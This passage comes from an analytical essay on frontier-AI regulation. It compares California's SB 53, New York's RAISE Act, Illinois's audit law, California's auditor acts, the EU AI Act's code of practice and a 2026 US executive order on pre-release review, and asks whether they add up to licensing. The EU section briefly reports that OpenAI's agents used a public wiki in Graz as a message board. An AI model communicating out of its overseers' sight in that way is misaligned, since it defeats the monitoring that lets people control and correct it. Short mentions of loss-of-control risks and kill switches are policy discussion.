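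On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, which could lead to a special session of the legislature. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he asked the agencies how to require outside evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of their frameworks, reports of a wider range of incidents, and a "kill switch" for emergencies. He had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement two years earlier.

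This is good evidence for the charge by drift. Less than a year after SB 53 became law, the governor who signed it moved to tighten it, and his proposal for independent verification builds on the frameworks that SB 53 made compulsory. But the break-ins prompted his proposals, and he might have asked for a kill switch even without SB 53. None of his four requests would require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

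### New York's first text and its replacement

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 reached Newsom. The June text resembled SB 1047 much more closely than SB 53 did. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

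Before releasing a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol precise enough that others could readily tell whether the developer had followed it. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists what the tests had to consider: misuse, modification, running the model with more computing power, escape from control, combination with other software, and use in building another frontier model. The bill barred the developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Another law-firm guide on Mondaq, also titled *New York's RAISE Act*, notes that the bill put no figure on "unreasonable". A third summary on Mondaq lists an annual outside audit among the duties.

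Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it. New York governors often sign a bill on the condition that the legislature later passes a "chapter amendment" with the revisions they want. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

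The amendment, New York Senate bill S. 8828, replaced the whole article and dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after signing, and Hochul signed its replacement on the 98th day, so the ban may have been in force for about a week. The new article takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
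| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for training | Same as SB 53 |
| Scale of harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| A model with an unreasonable risk | The developer may release it | The developer may not release it | The developer may release it |
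| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | None | Compulsory for large developers |

New York copied California's law almost word for word. The two laws have identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amending bill's opening findings also repeat California's statement that developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice. The companies' practice therefore became law in California and then in New York, as the drift argument predicts. But copying California weakened New York's law, because it meant giving up a stricter rule that the New York legislature had already passed.

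Like California, New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, by up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Companies therefore have the same reason to promise less, with slightly higher fines at stake. The amended article contains no whistleblower rules.

### Whether registration is a licence

*Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. The rule covers training as well as release. It applies to models that operate even partly in New York, so a company can't avoid it by being based in San Francisco.

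The rest of the section does not set up a licence, though that sentence describes one when read alone. The statement covers the developer's identity, offices, owners and contacts, but nothing about its models. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if the details change or the model changes hands. The section does not let the state office reject a statement because it distrusts the company or dislikes its filters, and it contains no procedure for removing a company from the register. Under this section, Dunmore could release the nerve-agent model after filing its form, naming three contacts and paying its bill.

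The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already licenses cryptocurrency businesses and can reject applicants or revoke licences. The RAISE Act has no equivalent of either power.

The penalty for not registering is also light. After a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of its costs. The daily fines come to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for any company the rule covers. An older state law provides a stronger remedy by letting the attorney general ask a court to stop a business that persistently acts illegally. A court could in principle bar an unregistered developer from operating in New York, but the developer could end the dispute by registering.

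The office prescribes the statement's form and decides what information it must contain, so a hostile official could keep demanding more and call every statement incomplete. A court would probably object, since the statute sets out what the statement is for. The office can also make rules, including new reporting and publication requirements, without another vote of the legislature. Those rules could add much more paperwork, but the power covers information and does not plainly extend to approving models.

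The register matters mainly for later legislation. New York already forbids large developers to operate without filing a statement, has an office to receive the statements, and makes the developers pay for it. To create licences, the legislature would need to add only a sentence or two letting the office refuse or cancel a statement on safety grounds. New York's law is closer in structure to a licence than any other state law described so far, and Volokh's argument about first steps that make later ones easier applies directly to it. But the register did not come from company frameworks. None of them contains anything like it, and California's law, which copied the frameworks first, has no register.

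### Filings so far, and what may follow

Hochul announced in September 2026 that the new office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), had hired its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DIGIT will receive the incident reports and the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. From 2028 it will also publish an annual report that may recommend changes to the law, so its staff could propose stricter rules each year.

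The state opened its registration portal in November and told companies to register by 1 January 2027. A spokesperson would not explain what the state would do if a company failed to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Hochul also launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review company frameworks. On 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws, the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reported. The amended law's duties do not begin until January, so no company can have broken it yet.

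Some of the law's supporters see it as a first step. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, her office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* quoted Alex Bores, the law's sponsor in the state assembly, as saying that it "sets the stage for greater disclosure, learning, and legislative action". Volokh would advise opponents to take such remarks seriously, although Bores did not mention permits.

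By September Hochul was considering extending the law. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that her government was studying kill switches, which could isolate or shut down an advanced model that had gone out of control. If the developer decides when to use the switch, the rule would be a safety requirement like the one in SB 1047. If a state official can order the developer to use it, New York would have the power to stop a model without requiring a licence.

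## Outside audits: Illinois's SB 315 and California's laws of 2026

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to follow their own frameworks, but neither requires an outside audit. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the third state to regulate large AI developers and the first to require them to hire an outside auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Two months later Governor Newsom signed two California acts, SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to hire one.

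### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois senators left SB 315 alone for more than a year, then took it up in May 2026. They filed the first amendment on 11 May, and by 27 May the bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, with sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reported that Pritzker said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling.

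Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats most of SB 53. It has the same computing threshold and $500 million revenue threshold, and it requires a framework to cover the same ten subjects. The duty to publish and follow a framework and the audit requirement both start on 1 January 2028, but a developer that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days to hire an auditor.

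The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. One rule requires the developer to follow its published framework, so much of the audit will compare what the developer did with what it promised. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The act refers to outside standards for conducting an audit, but those standards don't set how safe a model has to be.

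If Dunmore's filters fell materially short of the promise in its framework, the auditor would have to report the shortfall, explain it, and recommend improvements. If Dunmore had lowered the promise before the audit, as SB 53 allows, the auditor would have no shortfall to report. This kind of audit gives a company's lawyers even more reason to prefer vague or modest promises.

Illinois does not accredit auditors. The developer chooses its own auditor, who must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see any material the job reasonably requires, without redactions, but the developer may insist that the auditor read it on the premises and take no notes or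 copies away.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details, so the auditor may know things about a model that the state doesn't.

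A bad report has no automatic consequences, and the developer doesn't have to adopt the recommendations or withdraw a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, as the law is now numbered, lets the attorney general sue a large developer for breaking its own framework or skipping the audit, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A bad report would give the attorney general a signed list of problems to investigate. The audit happens once a year regardless of when the company releases models, so Dunmore could release its model on Monday and not hear from the auditor until the autumn.

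### California's two acts

California's SB 813 lets auditors earn official recognition as "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify. It must consider applicants' technical expertise and their independence from the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for revoking the title, for instance from an auditor that misrepresents its work or has poor cybersecurity.

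The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework", and the text supports that description. The act does not require developers to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system. It doesn't create a certificate for models either, since the state designates the auditor and must publish a notice that it isn't endorsing any system.

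A developer that volunteers gains a little in court. If someone sues over harm from its model, an auditor's use of a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Dunmore could show a jury a clean report, and the jury could still find it careless. The clause doesn't favour the developer, so victims could presumably bring up a bad report too.

Under an early draft of California's SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms to certify AI models and applications, and to decertify those that fell short (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. By January 2026 lawmakers had dropped that presumption and proposed a state commission instead, according to the Office of Senate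 Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which lists the organisation Fathom as the bill's source. A later draft, described in the California Assembly's *SB 813*, mentioned assessing models against an "advanced safety standard". The final act includes neither the commission nor the standard.

The compulsory rule in AB 1405 applies to auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency. Such an audit checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires Dunmore to follow its framework, so if Dunmore voluntarily paid a firm to check that it was doing so, that firm would have to register.

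Registered auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous year, held a responsible job at the company in the area under audit. Their reports must describe each deficiency, state whether the company followed its internal safety protocols, and list what the auditor couldn't examine. Under AB 1405 the report goes to the company, which does not have to publish it or send it to the state.

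The agency can strike an auditor off its register for breaking these rules, after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. AB 1405 does not expressly let the agency reject an auditor who supplies the required information, but otherwise the system works much like a licence to audit.

### How an audit could turn into a licence

A private auditor can come to do a licensing official's job even if no licensing law passes. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported AB 1405, told lawmakers that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", as Citizen Portal reported. Financial audits also show the danger that opponents of licensing see. American public companies must file accounts checked by an outside auditor, and a stock exchange can remove a company that fails to file them, so an auditor who refuses to sign can help push a company off the exchange.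 Congress tightened the system in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, by requiring public companies' auditors to register with a new oversight board that can bar them from the work.

For AI, the most direct route would be a law that makes a clean report a condition of release. None of the three acts does this, and SB 813 expressly rules out even a compulsory audit under its own provisions. The Illinois act makes the audit compulsory but lets a developer with a terrible report go on releasing models. If no auditor would take the job, the developer would face a fine but could still release. (A committee amendment to SB 1047 in 2024 would have required an accredited auditor's certificate before release, but lawmakers dropped it.)

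Insurance could have the same effect without any change in the law. If insurers refused to cover developers without clean audit reports, and Dunmore's business customers bought only from insured companies, Dunmore would need the auditor's approval to sell its model. None of the acts requires developers to carry insurance. A requirement set by insurers isn't strictly a licence, but it could still keep a model off the market. An insurer looking for a reliable auditor might well start with California's list of IVOs.

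The early draft of SB 813 offered certified developers protection from liability. Victims normally have to prove carelessness, and a state-backed presumption that a certified company had taken reasonable care would have made that harder. A cautious company might have refused to release anything without a certificate, and it would have feared losing one. Since the attorney general would have chosen the certifying bodies and decided whether to renew them, the state would have had indirect influence over releases. The final act keeps only the clause on relevance. Illinois's SB 315 offers no protection from liability, since its duties are additional to those under other laws, and AB 1405 doesn't deal with developers' liability.

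Illinois requires audits but doesn't choose the auditors, and California will regulate auditors without making audits compulsory. A state that did both would have a licensing system only if it also blocked the release of models that failed. Illinois could add that step with very little drafting because its legislature also copied New York's register. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not train, release or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Like New York's law, the act doesn't let the agency reject a statement on safety grounds. If the legislature later required a clean audit report with each statement, developers would need an auditor's approval to train models as well as to release them. The argument that licensing could develop gradually is therefore stronger for Illinois's act than for SB 53, which has neither an audit requirement nor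 a register.

But lawmakers have not moved steadily in that direction. California signed its two acts two months after Illinois acted, yet it kept audits voluntary. It had already removed the certificate from SB 813.

### The $500 million line

OpenAI and Anthropic backed some of these laws, and OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a federal law included an annual audit at the developer's expense. A critic could see this as an effort to raise rivals' costs.

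The Illinois threshold weakens that reading considerably. As with SB 53, the rivals who must pay are mostly very large companies such as Google and Meta, and a laboratory that has raised billions from investors is exempt while its sales are small. OpenAI and Anthropic would have more of an advantage over a company that has just crossed the threshold. If an audit cost $5 million, it would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 1% of that revenue, and one with $50 billion 0.01%. The audit's cost is still unlikely to decide who survives in a business where a single training run can cost over $100 million.

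Large developers could gain more from helping to set the standards. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. If insurers or courts come to rely on the resulting standards, companies that already meet them will have an advantage. SB 813 has no revenue threshold to protect small firms from that indirect pressure.

AB 1405 may favour a different group of incumbents, licensed accountants. Those who follow their own professional standards count as meeting the act's independence rules and, if they cover the required subjects, its rules on report contents. A small group of machine-learning researchers offering the same audit would have to follow the act's longer list of rules, though they may know more about the models.

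### Too early or too weak

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, its witness, Laura Bennett, said that nobody had objective standards for judging AI auditors, and that a registry without clear standards would produce audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust". The final act gives the state until 2029 and directs auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", a qualification that partly supports her point. Cost was another objection. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, although the act now funds the registry with auditors' fees.

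Companies that operate nationally also have to follow several overlapping laws, which Levi and colleagues call an "emerging patchwork". Illinois partly addresses this by letting its agency designate a federal law that developers may follow instead, but only if that law requires equivalent audits. A federal law on disclosure alone would not qualify.

Opponents of licensing might pay more attention to a remark by Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House. The Daily Herald reported that he compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, and said governments had built safeguards for each instead of banning it or leaving it alone. Airliners need government certification, so air travel is an awkward example for reassuring people who worry about permits. Ellerveld called AB 1405 "a good first step". Neither man asked for AI licences, but Volokh's advice to look at what a measure's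 supporters want next would apply to both.

People who want stricter rules have good reason to think the audits are too weak. Even in Illinois, the company writes the promises, picks and pays the auditor, and removes sensitive passages before the public or the state reads the report. An auditor can confirm that Dunmore tested its model as promised without having to judge whether the tests were any good. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute feared that licensing would become a box-ticking exercise, and her objection applies more strongly to an audit when the only penalties for failing are a fine and some lost reputation.

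MLex (2026) expects California's acts to preview what other states will do in 2027. Nine days after signing them, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how California could require independent verification of developers' frameworks, which suggests he found the acts insufficient.

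## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Most of the Act covers particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, but one chapter covers general-purpose models. Its strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the Act's term for frontier models. Developers of these models must reduce the dangers as well as report them, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to take a model off the European market.

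### Which models the strictest rules cover

*Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The Act has no revenue threshold, so a start-up with no sales can fall under its strictest rules if it can pay for the training, which the European Commission has estimated at tens of millions of euros. The Commission can change the computing threshold, and it can give a smaller model the same status if it decides the model is just as dangerous. This second power partly answers Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small specialised models.

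*Article 52* in the European Commission's edition requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice may arrive while the model is still in training. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply, but the developer can still train and release the model, so the process works more like registration than licensing.

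### What the Act demands beyond disclosure

Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These are transparency duties, as are notifying the Commission and reporting serious incidents, two of the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

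Developers must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. They must protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack. These extra duties apply to open models too.

In California, Dunmore can publish its nerve-agent result and release the model the same morning. In the EU, Dunmore must also reduce the risk, and it breaks the law if its filters fail too often, even if it has been honest about the result. The Act doesn't define "too often", whereas SB 1047 used the word "unreasonable", which courts know how to interpret. The EU left the details largely to a code of practice.

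### The Safety and Security chapter

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts to help developers comply with the Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. Its chairs were the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and the policy researcher Matthias Samwald, and it had six vice-chairs, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

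Companies that sign the chapter first write a safety framework that sets out how they will look for, test for and reduce systemic risks. They must send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The framework must include criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The company chooses these criteria, but researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, point out that they must be measurable, tied to what the model can do, and settled in advance. The company then compares its test results with the criteria and goes ahead only if every systemic risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must improve the safeguards and test again, or hold the model back.

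For each model, the company also writes a report on the tests, the safeguards and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable. The report must reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, though a company that is late despite acting in good faith can take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim version. The AI Office may therefore first see the report on the day of release, and nobody there has to read it before customers start using the model.

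| | A company framework | The code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | The company picks them | Every signatory assesses weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and looks for others |
| Acceptable risk | The company decides, and some frameworks don't say | The company decides, in advance and in measurable terms |
| Stopping | Some companies name the conditions | Signatories go ahead only if the risks meet their own criteria |
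| Outside testers | The company decides whether to use them | Compulsory, with exceptions such as a model similar to one already shown to be safe |
| Serious incidents | The company decides what to report | First report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Breaking the promises | Bad publicity, and perhaps a lawsuit | Possible evidence of a breach of the Act, which carries fines |

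OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework leaves out persuasion, but the company must still assess harmful manipulation because it signed the code, which lists that danger.

The code's rule on stopping matters more for the argument about licences. The code kept the conditions for halting that California's SB 53 left out. Anthropic had already signed the code when it dropped its own promise to pause in February 2026, so it is still committed to holding back a model that fails the company's own criteria.

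The value of that commitment depends on how easily a company can change the criteria. Signatories can update their frameworks, so CSET seems optimistic in thinking that setting the criteria beforehand prevents companies from adjusting their risk tolerance when a release is near. Dunmore could still lower the target for its filters over a weekend, as it could under SB 53. But it would have to explain the change to the AI Office, which can ask questions and can now seek fines.

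### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies initially signed the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. According to TechInformed, the first list had no Chinese developers. A later version of the Commission's list has 21 names, including Anthropic.

Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, also said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety chapter, which is the part of the code closest to a company framework. According to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*, the company said that other parts of the code and the Act were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright rules an "over-reach".

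Developers that don't sign the code must still show by other means that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta stayed out, so "forcing" is too strong. But a company that signs is mostly choosing how to meet a legal duty, which makes the code much less voluntary than the Seoul commitments.

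### What company frameworks could have influenced

Company frameworks probably did little to shape the Act itself, because the first one appeared after the EU's member states and the European Parliament had agreed their positions. According to European Sources Online, the member states agreed theirs in December 2022 and the Parliament agreed its own on 14 June 2023. The Parliament's text already obliged the makers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. Anthropic published the first company framework three months later, on 19 September.

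Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act on 9 December 2023. OpenAI's framework came out nine days later, and Google DeepMind's the following May. Anthropic's policy was therefore the only one that could have influenced the negotiators, and it was less than twelve weeks old when they finished. Like SB 1047's, the Act's main threshold is an amount of computing and doesn't come from company frameworks.

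Drafters worked on the code from the autumn of 2024 to July 2025, when the leading developers already had frameworks and many companies had signed the Seoul commitments. The code's acceptance criteria serve the same purpose as the Seoul thresholds for intolerable risk, and earlier company policies clearly contained similar rules on weight security and on stopping. Williams and Freund call company frameworks a foundation for EU law, which is true of the code but much less true of the Act.

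The code now also influences companies' safety frameworks. In August 2025, METR (2025) released a template for companies writing a framework, based mainly on the code and secondarily on METR's own survey of company policies. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is another sign of the code's influence.

Company practice thus entered EU regulation through the code of practice. Legislators wrote a general duty to reduce risk, experts filled in the details largely from what companies were already promising, and the Commission confirmed the code as an adequate way to comply. The experts could make the code stricter in the same way, without a vote in the Parliament, but they couldn't use it to create a licence that the Act doesn't provide for.

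### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It now has four main powers.

The European Commission can demand documents and information from developers. Under *Article 91* in its edition of the Act, the developer "shall supply the information requested" and remains responsible if its lawyers give false answers.

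The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and the developer must provide access. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the AI Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The wording of this power matters a good deal for the licensing question.

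The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53. The Commission can also fine developers for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

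The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their data or taken part in informal talks. Another set covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received the second set, though Mondaq reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

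On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report. The Act requires such reports "without undue delay". Cornelißen cites a news report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks, but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the incident report had arrived.

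On 11 September Regnier told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission was also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

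By the middle of September the Commission had asked questions and made threats, but had announced no fine and no order against a model. Its first six weeks show that it is willing to use its mildest powers quickly, but give little indication of whether it would pull a popular American model off the market.

### Whether a power to recall amounts to a licence

Developers do not need the Commission's approval before training or releasing a model, so the Act does not create a licensing system. Dunmore has to notify the Commission, reduce the risk and, if it has signed the code, send in its report by Monday. It can then release the model even if no official has acted. The Commission can take the model off the European market if it later finds the model too dangerous.

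Stan's (2026) news report *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release. Even if it can, nothing in the Act makes a developer wait for the result. The Commission's authority over unreleased models is also uncertain because, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act doesn't cover models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. However, the Commission does apply the rules to a finished model that a company keeps in-house if its use is essential to a product or service for others.

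Opponents of licensing can make a serious case from the wording of Article 93 of the AI Act, which sets the loosest test for the harshest measures. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, the article requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate".

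A company with hundreds of millions of potential European customers would be reckless to ignore that. It has the same reason to seek informal approval before a launch as developers would have had with the Frontier Model Division in the first version of SB 1047. The Commission says it is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. Informal approval could be worse for a developer than a formal licence, which at least involves an application and a decision that can be appealed.

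Article 93 also lets a developer under scrutiny offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding on that developer by a decision, without new legislation. If a developer promised not to release its next model until the filters stopped 99 of every 100 requests, the binding commitment would look a lot like a licence with conditions.

The AI Act seems closer to ordinary product regulation than to licensing. Companies can sell most toys in Europe without prior official approval, and authorities can order dangerous ones off the market. The Act uses the same terms, withdrawal and recall. A model stays on sale until the Commission acts, so delay helps the developer. The developer can also challenge a decision against it in the EU's courts.

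The AI Act requires pre-market checks for some finished AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July 2026, makes the AI Office responsible for testing certain high-risk systems, such as some uses of biometric identification, before they go on sale. Outside bodies do most of the testing, which must verify that a system "may be placed on the market". The legislators did not extend this permit wording to the general-purpose models underneath those systems.

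The argument that Europe already has a licence in practice needs evidence that developers wait for the AI Office's approval. Altman's complaint to the Senate in May 2025 about delays in Europe is weak evidence of this. The Act's duties for models did not start until that August, so other European rules probably caused most of those delays.

The drift argument is better supported. The AI Office is acquiring test facilities, scientific advisers and copies of every signatory's framework. Once the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect, from December 2027, it will also have experience of deciding what may go on sale. If the EU later wanted to license models, it would already have done much of the expensive preparation. It would still have to amend the Act, which took more than three years to pass, though the amendments of July 2026 took less than eight months.

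## The White House's voluntary review of new models in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites AI developers to show the government their most capable models before releasing them. The order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models, and Anthropic had to take both offline. By the end of the month OpenAI was offering a new model only to customers the administration had approved. Critics on the left and the right now argue that the United States has a licensing system that Congress never voted for.

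### The federal rules that came before

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 created the first federal reporting duty for frontier models. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to require companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their red-teaming. This was a transparency duty, since the order gave officials no power to stop a model. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

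OpenAI and Anthropic also had voluntary testing agreements that let the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology see major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for public release of the results, and they left out other frontier developers. In May 2026 Google and Microsoft also agreed to give the government access to their models, the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reported.

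In a June 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed putting CAISI, the department's testing office, at the centre of a federal law. According to AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on the safety of specific models.

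### From Mythos to the order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security holes in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave access to the model only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences first.

The discovery alarmed the White House. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned executive order, and an early, unsigned draft would have made government vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Some officials publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. A mandatory review need not be a licence, but FDA approval of a new drug is a licence, so some officials may have had licensing in mind.

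By May the review in the draft order had become voluntary. The draft gave the government 90 days with a model and ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but put it off, saying that he did not like "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI czar, and other technology leaders. The version he signed twelve days later cut the 90 days to 30. The callers did not need to ask him to rule out mandatory licensing, because the May draft already did, so the most obvious thing they won was the shorter review period.

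Sacks blamed Anthropic for the government's new interest in vetting. In late June he said that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). This fits his older complaint that Anthropic uses fear to bring about regulation. If that was Anthropic's plan, it backfired, because Anthropic was the first company the government acted against. The episode connects company practice with government control, though less directly than in California. Anthropic tested Mythos for dangerous abilities and held it back, much as a safety framework prescribes, and officials concluded from the results that they should be testing models too.

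### How the review is meant to work

The order gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a four-step process.

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests that measure how good a model is at cyberattack and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model".
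2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The order places the 30-day period before a model's release to partners, though news reports often described it as a wait before public release. The public might therefore wait longer than 30 days, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves.

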